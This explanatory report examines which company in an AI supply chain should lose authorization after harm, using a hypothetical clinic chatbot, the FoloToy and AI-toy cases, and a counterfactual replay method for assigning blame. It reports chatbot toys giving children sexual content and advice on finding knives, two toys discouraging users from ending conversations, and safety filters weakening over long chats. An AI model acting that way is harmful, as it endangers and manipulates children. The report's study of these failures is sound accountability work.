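# Who should lose authorization when a downstream AI deployment causes harm

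## What authorizations does an AI product depend on, and who can withdraw them?

An AI product usually passes through several companies, together called the AI stack. One company trains the underlying model, another rents out access to it, and a third builds it into something people use. Each needs authorizations, which are permissions to operate, such as a certificate from a regulator, an account with a supplier or a place in an app store. Whoever grants an authorization can usually withdraw it. When an AI product injures someone or gives dangerous advice, a government or supplier may withdraw an authorization, and must then choose which company should lose it. The choice matters because the companies differ greatly in what they could have done to prevent the harm and in how many other people rely on them.

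### A clinic chatbot and the companies behind it

In an invented example, a twelve-person firm sells a chatbot to medical clinics. Patients type in their symptoms at any hour, and the chatbot answers simple questions, books appointments and is supposed to pass urgent cases to a nurse. The chatbot runs on a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) trained by a large AI laboratory, and the firm pays a cloud company for access to it. One night a patient reports chest pain, and the chatbot tells them to take an antacid and wait until Monday.

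The laboratory, or model developer, chooses the training data, trains and tests the model, teaches it to refuse certain requests and decides how to release it. Nobody further down the stack knows as much about the model's weaknesses. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) that this privileged knowledge is a good reason to hold developers to account. Wang, Selbst and colleagues point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2026) that developers also retain access to the core components of their systems after release and can still control what they have released. This holds for a model that customers reach over the internet, but much less for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

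The cloud company is the platform provider. It runs the model on its own machines, decides who may open an account, vets customers and can monitor traffic for signs of misuse. Model hubs, which host models for others to download, and online marketplaces belong to this layer too. Platform providers have very large numbers of customers. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from just over 1,000 organizations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year. It also reports that the Hugging Face hub held over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified copies of earlier ones. At that scale, a platform provider can screen customers for obvious warning signs but is unlikely to know how any one clinic handles chest pain.

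The deployer, here the small firm, has that knowledge. Its engineers write the instructions that the model receives before every conversation. They connect it to the booking system and a library of medical information, and decide which patients may use it and when a human takes over. The clinic shares some of this control, since its managers decide whether a nurse reads the overnight messages. Some laws assign separate duties to the builder of a product and the organization that uses it. Commenters told NTIA that an AI system's effects on people depend largely on the context in which it is used, and that testing before deployment cannot find every risk.

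Each company therefore has only some of the information needed to prevent harm. The laboratory may know that its model is unreliable at judging how urgent a symptom is, while the firm knows that patients with chest pain write in at night. Neither fact does much to prevent harm unless the other company learns it, which is why NTIA called for developers to tell deployers about intended uses, and for deployers to report modifications and actual effects back to developers.

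The boundaries between the layers can also move. If the firm fine-tunes the model, meaning that it trains it further on a small set of its own data, such as old conversations between patients and receptionists, it takes over part of the developer's work without knowing the model as well as the developer does. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data unintentionally weakened a model's safety training. Fine-tuning typically costs under 1 per cent as much as the original training, so a firm of twelve can easily afford it. When Williams and colleagues wrote, verified cases of concrete harm from such changes were still scarce, which they attributed partly to the difficulty of proving that a modification was the cause.

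One company may also fill every role. OpenAI trains the GPT models and runs the GPT Store, a marketplace for products built on them. If it also built and ran a clinic chatbot, a regulator would not have to decide how to divide a sanction between companies, but would still have to decide whether to withdraw the chatbot or the model it runs on.

### What governments can withdraw

The most familiar authorization is a public licence or certificate. A chatbot that only books appointments probably needs none, but one that assesses symptoms may count as a medical device. The firm would then need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration in the United States or, for most such software in the European Union, a certificate from a notified body, a private organization that governments appoint to assess products. Each authorization covers a particular product for a particular purpose, and the agency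 or body that issued it can suspend or withdraw it without affecting the underlying model.

Most general-purpose models, by contrast, need no licence before release in the United States or the European Union. The EU's AI Act does place duties on the companies that develop them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these companies must publish a summary of their training data and, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative inside it. Developers of the most capable models, which pose "systemic risk", must also notify the Commission and take steps to keep the model safe and secure. They do not have to wait for the Commission's approval after notifying it. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines and, in serious cases, by having a model restricted or taken off the market.

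American law requires less. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced models, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus on the same approach, in which developers write and publish a safety plan. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets up a voluntary scheme through which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. A clause in the same section says that it does not authorize mandatory licensing of new models. In September six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed further commitments on independent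 audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took this as a sign that the country would stick to self-regulation.

Events in the summer of 2026 showed that a government can still stop a model that never needed a licence. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to both. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it got the go-ahead for a broad release only in July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps together amount to licensing in practice. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but the events it cites are on record. The article overstates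 its case when it calls the export controls a stark contradiction of the June order, because the clause limits only what its own section authorizes and leaves older powers such as export law unchanged.

A better complaint is that nobody outside can read the rules. The administration finished its framework for these models in August, but it was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). (Adam Conner also wrote the think tank's article.) A company with an ordinary licence can look up what would make it lose the licence and how to get it back. Developers under an unpublished framework may know less about both, and their customers know less still.

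Governments also grant authorizations as buyers. If the clinic belonged to a US federal agency, an official there would have to approve the chatbot's security before staff could use it. The official could later cancel that approval, and the clinic would then have to stop using the chatbot, though the firm could still sell it to private clinics. The government can also sanction the developer of the underlying model. After a dispute over contract terms, the Defense Department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which threatens the company's military work. The Center for American Progress recounts that the two have been fighting since February, partly in the federal courts. A supplier can face such a sanction even if its products have injured no one, because purchasing approval depends on whether the government trusts the supplier, and safety is only one factor in that trust.

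### What other companies can withdraw

The authorization that matters most to the clinic chatbot from day to day is a contract. The firm has an account with the cloud company, has accepted its terms of use, and usually has to follow the laboratory's usage policy too. These contracts commonly let the supplier suspend or close an account when a customer breaks the rules, without a court order or a regulator's finding. The supplier can act within hours, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it cut off a maker of AI toys. If the laboratory closes the account, the chatbot stops answering at once, because every reply depends on a model running on someone else's machines.

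A marketplace listing is a weaker form of authorization. An app store or model hub can remove a product so that new customers no longer find it there, but copies already installed may keep working. The firm can also sell directly to clinics without a listing. How much a company fears losing its listing depends on how many of its customers come through it.

Many of the authorizations that anyone can withdraw today are therefore either private or attached to a finished product. This gives much of the power to punish to model developers and platform providers, who are part of the stack and may share the blame. If a laboratory closes the firm's account after the chest-pain incident, it is judging a case in which its own training of the model may have caused the harm. Deployers rarely have such power over developers. The firm can switch to another provider, but losing one small customer hardly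 affects a laboratory, and Wang and colleagues note that deployers increasingly depend on a few developers for models, data and computing power.

Private withdrawal also has a technical limit. If the firm had downloaded an open-weight model and run it itself, the laboratory could revoke the licence and sue, but it would have no account to close and no way to switch the model off. To stop the model, someone would have to act against the firm or any company that rents it computers.

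### The ladder of sanctions

Losing an authorization outright is the most severe of several possible steps. Their names vary between industries and contracts, but the steps are much the same, and the clinic chatbot could face any of them.

| Sanction | What it would mean for the clinic chatbot | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered correction | The firm must fix the handling of chest pain by a set date, and the chatbot stays in use | The firm shows that the fix works |
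| Restriction | The chatbot may book appointments but may not discuss symptoms | The authority lifts the limit |
| Suspension | The chatbot may not operate for now | The firm meets stated conditions |
| Revocation | The firm loses its authorization with no set end | The firm applies again from the start |
| Recall | Clinics that already have the chatbot must stop using it | The firm has removed or repaired every copy |

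Recall is hard to place on the ladder because it applies to a different set of products. A suspension or revocation can stop new sales while leaving existing copies in use, whereas a recall reaches those existing copies. The difference is large for a car or a drug but nearly disappears for a hosted chatbot, because the clinics hold no copy and closing one account removes the product everywhere. Similarly, the export controls on Anthropic's models in June cut off both existing and prospective users.

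The requirements for resuming normal operation also differ by step. After a correction, the firm may only have to show that it has fixed one fault. After a suspension or revocation, it will often need recertification, which means new testing and approval of the whole product. A small firm can lose more income during the months it waits than the repair itself costs.

### How revocation differs from a fine

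A fine punishes a firm for past harm but leaves the chatbot answering patients, and if the firm finds the fine cheaper than the repair, it may leave the fault in place. Revocation stops the chatbot, which prevents further harm from that product even if the firm has learned nothing. It also works on firms that can't pay a fine. A company with $100,000 in the bank can't pay most of a $5 million fine, but it still needs access to a model to run a chatbot.

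Revocation also costs the company money, in the form of lost future profit. If the chatbot brings in $400,000 of profit a year and would have sold for another five years, losing it costs the firm about $2 million. A company therefore has a stronger reason to be careful with a promising product than with a failing one, because it has more future profit to lose.

That cost does not depend on the damage done. A legislator can make fines rise with the harm, and can raise them further to account for offenders who are not caught. If regulators catch one case in four, a fine of four times the harm makes the expected penalty equal to the harm. Revocation cannot be adjusted this way. The firm loses its $2 million whether the antacid advice led to $50,000 of hospital bills, in which case the penalty is forty times the damage, or went to hundreds of patients and caused $20 million of harm, in which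 case it is a tenth. A suspension is easier to fit to the case because a regulator can vary its length. Three months without the chatbot, for example, would cost the firm about $100,000.

The mismatch is larger for companies further up the supply chain. A general-purpose model may earn its developer billions of dollars a year, nearly all of it from customers who have nothing to do with clinics. Revoking the developer's right to offer that model because of the chest-pain incident would cost the developer thousands of times what the patient lost.

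## What happened when AI toys gave children dangerous answers?

In 2025, OpenAI cut off FoloToy, a Singapore company that sells a $99 teddy bear called Kumma. A child holds down a button and speaks, and a chatbot answers. The case began when the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that publishes a yearly report on unsafe toys, bought four toys with chatbots inside for its 2025 edition: Kumma, Curio's Grok, Miko 3 and Robot MINI.

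Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) reported in *Trouble in Toyland 2025* that when PIRG's researchers talked to the toys, some would discuss sex in depth or suggest where a child could find matches or knives. Two at times discouraged the researchers from ending the conversation. Toymakers market such products for ages 3 to 12, but most run on the same technology as chatbots for adults, which OpenAI does not recommend for children. All the evidence came from adults testing the toys, and PIRG did not claim that Kumma had injured a child.

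Kumma did worst on sexual topics. It explained fetishes at length and brought up ones the researchers had not mentioned. FoloToy let the bear's owners choose which model answered, which makes it harder to tell whose model was at fault. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that the sexual conversations happened on OpenAI's GPT-4o, the default, while the advice on finding knives, pills and matches came from tests with a model from another developer, Mistral. But Harding (2025), in *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, says that a Kumma that explained how to light a match was running on GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model. If Landymore is right, OpenAI's suspension addressed only the sexual conversations PIRG found, and owners who had chosen Mistral may have noticed no change.

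### The suspension and the week-long audit

PIRG published its report on 13 November 2025. OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day later, saying the company had broken policies that forbid any use of OpenAI's services to exploit, endanger or sexualize anyone under 18. Harding notes that OpenAI did not disclose the terms of the suspension, so outsiders could not tell how long it would last or what FoloToy had to do to end it.

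FoloToy also stopped selling the bear. According to OODA Loop's *AI-Powered Stuffed Animal Pulled From Market After Disturbing Interactions With Children*, its first statement promised an internal audit of the model's safety, the content filters, data protection and the safeguards for conversations with children. The company later wrote in *Building AI Toys for Families* that the pause was its own choice and "was not a regulatory requirement". No agency had ordered it, but FoloToy had just lost access to its default model. In Must Share News' *S'pore firm's AI teddy back on shelves after suspension*, FoloToy points out that it was the only one of the three start-ups PIRG named to suspend sales voluntarily.

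FoloToy said the audit took "a full week". On 24 November, eleven days after the report and during the Christmas season, the company announced that sales were resuming. It said it had tightened its content rules and sent new safeguards to the toys through its cloud system. Such an update can also reach bears that families already own.

The changes seem to have fixed at least the faults that PIRG had found. When the group tested Kumma again in December, the bear no longer explained fetishes or how to light matches, and FoloToy now quotes PIRG's verdict that it was "better behaved". But PIRG had no power to keep the bear off the market. FoloToy decided for itself when the bear was safe enough to sell, and put it back on sale more than two weeks before the retest came out.

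In February 2026, US senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal were still asking FoloToy why its safeguards had failed and how it had updated them since (Office of Senator Blackburn, 2026). FoloToy had told them that the German testing company TÜV Rheinland tests its products, and they asked what those tests were and whether TÜV Rheinland had ever tested an AI product before. A parent deciding whether to buy the bear in November would have had even less information about the repair.

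### Which model did the bear use afterwards?

Reports soon after the relaunch disagreed about which AI model Kumma used. Malay Mail (2025) carried a news agency story that cited FoloToy's website and said Kumma now ran on a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Landymore checked the web portal where owners choose a model and found two versions of GPT-5.1, then OpenAI's newest model, among the options, which suggested that the suspension had already ended.

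FoloToy's own pages don't fully support either account. The FoloToy store page mentions Coze only as a feature that lets owners load their own Coze chatbot into the bear, not as the standard model. An undated FoloToy page for a panda toy, which also describes Kumma, advertises the product as "Powered By GPT" without giving a version. In its later account of the audit, the company wrote that its toys do not rely on any single model provider by default. Most likely, owners could choose among models from several suppliers, including GPT-5.1, but the default after the relaunch is unknown.

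It is also uncertain whether OpenAI ever restored FoloToy's account. Landymore's headline states that it did, but the article says only that OpenAI "seemingly" did so, and neither company answered a request for confirmation. The GPT-5.1 options could in principle have come through another company's account.

Something similar may have happened with another toy. The Chinese company Alilo advertised its Smart AI Bunny as running on GPT-4o mini, and in December 2025 PIRG published a video of the bunny discussing what "kink" means. OpenAI told Harding that it had no direct relationship with Alilo, had seen no traffic from Alilo's domain, and was investigating. Either the advertisement was false or the bunny reached the model by a route that OpenAI could not easily see, which would make it hard for OpenAI to know which account to close.

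Even a lasting suspension would have had a limited effect on FoloToy. The bear already worked with a rival's model, so the company could switch by changing a setting and keep selling from its own website. The suspension probably hurt FoloToy more through publicity, because parents learned that OpenAI thought the bear broke its rules.

### How easily a toymaker can open an account

In March 2026 PIRG published a second investigation, this time of the AI companies. Using the name "PIRG AI Toy Inc.", its researchers applied for developer accounts, which let a business build products on a model. According to Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, most companies required only an email address, a credit card and a ticked box accepting the terms.

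Futurism reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions". Only Anthropic asked what applicants meant to build and whether it was for minors. The researchers then used three of the platforms to build chatbots that imitated an AI teddy bear, each in under 15 minutes. NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* identifies the three as Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Anthropic's question did not stop the researchers from building the bear, but it gave the company information it could check later. Applicants can lie, so a company that asks about children but never looks at the finished product will mostly stop honest applicants.

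The same investigation found more than two dozen toys whose sellers said they used models from leading AI companies. Gadget Review went further, stating in its headline that more than 20 toys "actually run" on ChatGPT, but the Alilo case shows that an advertisement is weak evidence of which model a toy uses. Google's terms barred developers from using its Gemini models in products for under-18s, while OpenAI allowed products for children as long as the products did not exploit, endanger or sexualize them. Gadget Review nevertheless lists Miko's robots and the BubblePal toys among those using Gemini.

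R.J. Cross, who led PIRG's research, told NBC News that AI companies call their models unsuitable for children but let other developers put them in toys and are "very hands-off about the question of safety". *AI chatbots aren't for kids* (Park, 2026), an appeal from PIRG's president, accuses the companies of outsourcing child safety to third parties that the public knows nothing about. The sign-up test supports the criticism of how the companies vet developers. It is weaker evidence about how they monitor accounts after sign-up, because the researchers built their chatbot in a quarter of an hour and never sold it, which left the companies little to detect.

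### The retailers act a year later

PIRG tested seven chatbot toys for its 2026 report and found much the same faults. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) describes two of the toys, the GoLabs AI Panda and Alilo's Smart AI Bunny. PIRG had already criticized the bunny eleven months earlier. Both toys gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous objects. The $120 panda gave a ten-point list of places to look for knives in a house. Both toys' filters became less reliable as conversations went on, so a short safety test could easily miss the problem. Another toy took photographs even though researchers had turned on the setting meant to prevent it.

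This time retailers responded, and by 20 November Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had pulled the toys that PIRG had flagged, according to Belsky (2026), in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*. More toys were removed after further tests. Tangermann (2026), in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents*, describes a plush cat from Contixo that NBC News easily got to describe rape and executions in graphic detail. On 23 November more than 150 child advocacy groups and experts, led by organizations including Fairplay, asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling such toys altogether.

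On 2 December, Amazon began removing AI toys from every brand it had not approved, and brands must now get its approval before listing one. They must offer an experience suitable for children, obey privacy law, get parental consent where the law requires it, and let parents control the child's activity and data, according to *Amazon removes AI toys from unapproved brands after safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon has not explained how it will judge whether a toy is suitable. In *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026), Fairplay's Rachel Franz said that the process remains unclear, that Amazon should make it transparent, and that a few toys had slipped through.

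The tests were probably not Amazon's only reason. California and New York had already passed temporary bans, starting in early 2027, on many of these toys, so Amazon would soon have had to stop some sales anyway. Other retailers have not gone as far. Walmart told Giella that it blocks AI toys that do not meet its certification requirements and may suspend or drop sellers who break its rules. eBay had not followed Amazon by early December, according to Franz.

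Amazon's rule covers toys that nobody has tested, which is its main advantage over removing toys one at a time. But it also penalizes makers who had taken more care. Fairplay's list of removed brands includes Miko and Curio. PIRG's researchers had noted improvements in the Miko 3, which lets parents switch off its chatbot completely, and Miko says that the 2026 report credited it with the most consistent safeguards. Curio's Grem toy did well in a BBC test that November, when it answered a question about how to run away from home by directing the user to adults. Until Amazon starts approving brands, it is treating both makers the same as the maker of the panda.

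In the same BBC test, a reporter discussed where babies come from with a £75 plush toy called Doubao, sold online in Britain as My Baby Bunny (Stan, 2026, *AI teddy for three-year-olds gave unprompted self-harm reply, BBC finds*). When she asked it to define the word "sexual", the toy seemed to mishear her, answered "I can't help with killing you" and told her to call the emergency services. The BBC asked the website that sold the toy, people in the industry and several companies that might have made it, but could not find out who did.

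In such a case, nobody can suspend the deployer because nobody knows who it is. The shop can still remove the toy, and the model's supplier can cut off the toy's access to the model if it can trace the traffic. A marketplace avoids the problem if it verifies a product's maker before listing the product. This is a good argument for pre-approval, even if the marketplace is poor at judging chatbots. Product liability law determines how far marketplaces are liable for what they sell.

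### The companies that lost nothing

FoloToy lost its model access, and a year later other toymakers lost their listings. The model developers lost no authorization. OpenAI kept selling access to GPT-4o after suspending FoloToy. The reports on Kumma describe no sanction against Mistral, although Landymore links Mistral's model to the advice about knives and pills.

In its defence, OpenAI told Harding that its "strict policies" apply to every developer, that it acts against those who break them, and that it runs classifiers (programs that automatically flag suspicious use) to help protect minors. However, OpenAI suspended FoloToy only after a consumer group had tested one of its bears and published the findings. OpenAI also decided that FoloToy was at fault, although OpenAI's own model had produced the sexual answers.

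FoloToy's account partly supports that judgment. The company writes that its own system-level rules govern child safety, whatever the underlying model does. If so, those rules should have stopped the bear's answers in November 2025 on any model, and FoloToy was responsible for their failure. The improvement after the audit also supports that judgment, since FoloToy apparently fixed in a week what it had failed to prevent.

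But FoloToy may have changed the model at the same time. Landymore suspects that most of the improvement came from replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.1. If so, the developer's model was responsible for much of the problem, and the new filters helped only a little. PIRG's retest can't settle this, because the researchers tested the bear as a whole. Separating the two causes would require testing the old model with the new filters and the new model with the old filters.

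## Which layer should answer for a harm, and how can its failure be shown?

Two people could agree on everything that happened with the teddy bear and still disagree about which company should have lost something, because they hold different rules of responsibility. Writers on AI supply chains mostly defend one of four:

- Under the deployer rule, the deployer answers because it chose the use.
- Under the developer rule, the model developer answers because it has the skill and the money.
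- Under the shared rule, every layer answers.
- Under the control rule, each company answers for what it controlled and could have known.

Most of these writers discuss safety duties or compensation, and not all of their arguments extend to the loss of an authorization.

### The four rules and their advocates

The first argument for the deployer rule is that the small firm chose to let a language model answer medical questions, and a business normally answers for the results of the tools it picks. In a 2024 Canadian case cited in *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and lost. The British government took a similar line in 2023. According to *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, the government left AI largely to each sector's existing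 regulators because it thought they best understood the context. Supporters also say that regulating uses protects innovation, since developers can experiment without a licence.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, doubt that last argument. They reply that rules on use can burden developers just as heavily, because customers who fear the compliance costs adopt less AI. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, note that people's liability for a tool's failure depends on which risks they could foresee and what precautions they took, but the deploying firm may not know about a weakness that the laboratory found in testing and kept confidential. Courts also sometimes allow claims against companies other than the deployer. Blycha and colleagues also cite a 2024 ruling in which an American judge allowed a claim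 that Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, had acted as the employer's agent.

Supporters of the developer rule begin with developers' capacity to act. Williams and colleagues call upstream developers a sensible place to start regulating because they generally have ample resources and can take effective measures. Ball and Ramakrishnan also count only five to ten American firms at the frontier, where systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that regulators can spot companies that are scaling up training by tracking their chip and energy use. An agency could know ten such companies well, but not a single cloud service's many thousands of customers.

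Several proposals would turn this into an authorization that a developer could lose. CSIS notes that OpenAI called for licensing powerful models in 2023. A bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would let developers above a computing threshold release a system only if they took part in a federal evaluation programme. A proposal in Lawfare would legally bind all frontier developers to an industry body's rules. In June 2026 Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed giving the government authority to block or deter dangerous deployments. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the company would be accused of wanting strict rules to lock in its own dominance. That suspicion is reasonable whenever companies likely to hold licences call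 for licensing, although they would also risk losing those licences.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the developer as a company instead of regulating its models one at a time. They suggest a trigger such as the company's yearly spending on AI research. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could outperform many frontier models at mathematics and coding because OpenAI had trained it to reason before answering. A legal threshold based on the computing used in training would almost certainly have missed it. Powerful products also combine several models with other software, so part of the risk lies outside any one model. If sanctions followed this approach, a laboratory could not escape a suspension by releasing much the same model under a new name, but the suspension could also halt all its models at once. Ball and Ramakrishnan are concerned with extreme dangers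 such as biological weapons and large-scale cyberattacks, so their argument gives little support for shutting down a developer over a case involving one patient and an antacid.

The shared rule comes mainly from debates about compensation. When many people contribute to a harm, each can blame another, which lawyers call the problem of "many hands". A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, notes that this has prompted calls for strict liability, which needs no proof of fault, and for enterprise liability, which treats the companies behind a product as one business. Brown cites interviews with 27 AI practitioners who readily acknowledged harms but thought addressing them was somebody else's job. That excuse protects a company less if every layer has to pay. But companies can't divide a suspension the way they can divide a single $50,000 damages award, because each suspended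 company loses its own business and its other customers lose their supplier.

The control rule has the widest support. BSA, a trade group for software companies, argues in *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* that each company's responsibilities should fit its role, because each sees a different part of the product. It distinguishes "integrators", which build a model into an application, from deployers, which use the application. BSA compares this to privacy law, which distinguishes the company that decides why to process personal data from the one that processes it on instruction.

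BSA represents companies that benefit from narrow responsibilities, but academics with less at stake reach nearly the same position. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, advise each organization to take on the tasks for which it has the information or ability, has substantially more of either than others in the chain, or has an opportunity to develop the ability. A firm that never tested its chatbot on chest pain therefore can't plead ignorance if a day of testing would have revealed the fault. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft helped to fund, would divide responsibility by each company's contribution, knowledge, control and power to prevent harm, but would keep the regulated business that uses the AI primarily responsible.

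Even people who accept the control rule can disagree about a particular case. The clinic chatbot reaches its model over the internet. Brown suggests that in such cases a regulator could assign responsibility primarily to the developer, which alone can change the model and can also monitor its use. BSA calls the deployer best placed to review the outputs and arrange human oversight. In an open letter that Brown quotes, European civil society groups say that downstream companies should handle human oversight and extra testing, but that giving them every duty would make AI systems less safe, because they lack the skills and access to change the model. Under that division, the deployer's side would answer for the chatbot's failure if nobody read the overnight messages, and the laboratory would answer for it if the cause was how it trained the model.

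### Four versions of the chest-pain incident

Suppose the laboratory's model normally tells anyone with chest pain to call an ambulance, and the firm, tired of complaints about false alarms, instructs it to stop. The firm rightly answers for any resulting harm under both the deployer rule and the control rule. Under the developer rule, the laboratory would lose its authorization even though the firm had switched off the laboratory's safeguard. The laboratory would then probably let customers change very little, which is one of the risks Williams and colleagues see in making upstream developers answer for downstream changes.

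The result reverses if the firm changed nothing and the model plays down chest pain whenever a patient mentions a recent meal. Forty other companies sell products built on the same model, and they all give the same advice. Brown warns that a single failure by the developer of a general-purpose model can cause errors for everyone downstream. Under the deployer rule, regulators would have to suspend all 41 firms individually, and a new firm could still launch with the same fault. The developer rule works well here. The control rule also points to the developer, but only if somebody notices that the incidents are connected, and each firm sees only its own incidents.

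The platform can also be at fault. Nine clinics tell the cloud company that chatbots on its service forget what patients wrote earlier in a conversation. The company files the complaints but warns neither the laboratory nor its other customers. A month later, a patient mentions chest pain early in a long conversation, and by the end the chatbot is treating the case as indigestion. Neither the deployer rule nor the developer rule applies to the cloud company. The shared rule does, but under it the firm and the laboratory lose authorization too. Under the control rule, the cloud company is responsible for failing to pass on what it knew. BSA's scheme describes no role for a company that only hosts other people's models.

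The hardest case is when each part is sound on its own. The laboratory trained its model to calm anxious people, which helps most users. The firm told it to keep replies short and offer the next free appointment, which suits a booking service. Together, these lead the chatbot to send a brief, soothing message and offer an appointment on Monday. Reed and colleagues point out that such risks can come from the interaction of technologies and may stay hidden until someone uses the product. Under the control rule, whoever could have tested the two parts together should answer for the harm, most obviously the firm, because it built the product. But if reasonable testing would have missed the failure, there may be nobody to punish. Someone would still have to stop the chatbot until the firm or the laboratory had fixed it.

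The control rule gives the most sensible answer in all four versions, but a regulator has to know what went wrong to apply it. A regulator can apply the deployer rule knowing little more than the name on the product.

### How far each company can see

The main objection to the control rule is therefore that failures are hard to trace. A company usually knows its direct suppliers and customers, may know who deals with them, and can see little beyond that. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) calls this limit the "accountability horizon". OpenAI reached it when it found no traffic from the maker of the talking bunny.

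A company can't see all the instructions a model follows when it answers a user. Neumann and colleagues describe how the developer writes some, companies further down add their own, and each company sees only what it wrote. Microsoft's Azure service suggests wording that tells the model to keep its rules confidential. The researchers gave six commercial models information about 50 demographic groups, sometimes in the system-level instructions and sometimes in the user's message. The same information produced more biased descriptions when it was in the instructions. The study did not cover medical advice, but it shows why a firm can check every word of its own instructions and still not know how the model will respond to the combined text.

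The firm can't examine the model itself much better. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) considers a downstream company that must explain its product's predictions but can't probe a supplier's model as it would its own. It has to build on its suppliers' explanations, which become less reliable as they pass down the chain. Companies may also prefer not to know. *No One to Blame* (2026) finds that each boundary between companies adds trade secrets, missing records and an opportunity to shift blame. One participant in that research compared this to Boeing blaming a supplier for a failure.

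Outsiders see even less. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 large model providers and used more than 13,000 public documents to trace links among about 9,700 organizations. But press releases and news articles leave out private deals, and the map covers the big providers most thoroughly, so a twelve-person supplier to clinics would probably not appear. A regulator investigating the chest-pain incident would have to demand the contracts just to learn which companies were involved.

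### Replaying the conversation

A tester can learn much of what the companies can't see by rerunning the logged conversation with one layer changed at a time and counting how often the chatbot fails. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents a tool that works on this principle to find which step in an AI agent's work caused a failure. The tool traces failures to steps instead of companies, but one of its operations swaps the model partway through, and the same method can separate the effects of different layers of the AI stack.

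It would take less work to have an AI model read the transcript and identify what caused the harm. But on one benchmark, the best accuracy Shah cites for finding the faulty step this way is only about 14 per cent. Newer models may do better, but a transcript still doesn't show what would have happened with a different model or different instructions.

For the clinic chatbot, the test has four runs:

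1. The tester sends the patient's messages to the bare model, in the exact version that answered that night, without the cloud company's filters or the firm's instructions.
2. The tester sends them to the hosted model, with the cloud company's settings and filters.
3. The tester sends them to the full product, which adds the firm's instructions, its medical library and a dummy copy of its booking system.
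4. The tester keeps everything the firm supplied, including its instructions, but swaps in a comparable model from another developer.

The tester repeats each run 1,000 times because a model's output is partly random, and it may give good advice in one run and bad advice in the next. The tester must use a dummy booking system, because the replays could otherwise fill the clinic's real calendar with fake appointments. The test also needs a clear definition of failure, which here means that the chatbot neither alerts a nurse nor tells the patient to call an ambulance.

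These invented results show three patterns, in failures per 1,000 trials:

| Likely cause | Bare model | Hosted model | Full product | Other model, same instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer's instructions | 4 | 6 | 310 | 295 |
| The model | 280 | 275 | 290 | 7 |
| The combination | 6 | 5 | 240 | 8 |

If the firm's instructions are the cause, the laboratory's model is reliable without them, and another developer's model fails almost as often with them. If the laboratory's model is the cause, it fails just as often without the instructions, and replacing it with another model nearly eliminates the failures. If the combination is the cause, either removing the instructions or replacing the model makes the system safe. Before accepting that last result, the tester should try the laboratory's model with ordinary medical instructions from several other companies. If it fails there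 too, the model has a wider weakness, and the laboratory bears more responsibility.

A jump between the first two columns would implicate the platform. For example, the cloud company might be truncating long conversations to save computing power, and losing the patient's early mention of chest pain as a result.

### Dividing the blame and checking the numbers

When two parts of a system cause a failure together, it is easy to count that failure twice. Swapping the model prevents 232 of the 240 failures and removing the instructions prevents 235, so each appears responsible for nearly all of them, and the two effects add up to 467. Shah avoids this double counting with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages each part's effect over every order in which the parts could be added.

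Suppose the other developer's model, hosted in the same way without the firm's instructions, also fails 5 times. Replacing it with the laboratory's model then makes no difference, but with the instructions in place, the same replacement raises the failures from 8 to 240. The average effect is (0 + 232) / 2 = 116 for the laboratory's model and (3 + 235) / 2 = 119 for the instructions. These shares add up to 235, the total number of extra failures, so the model and the instructions each get about half.

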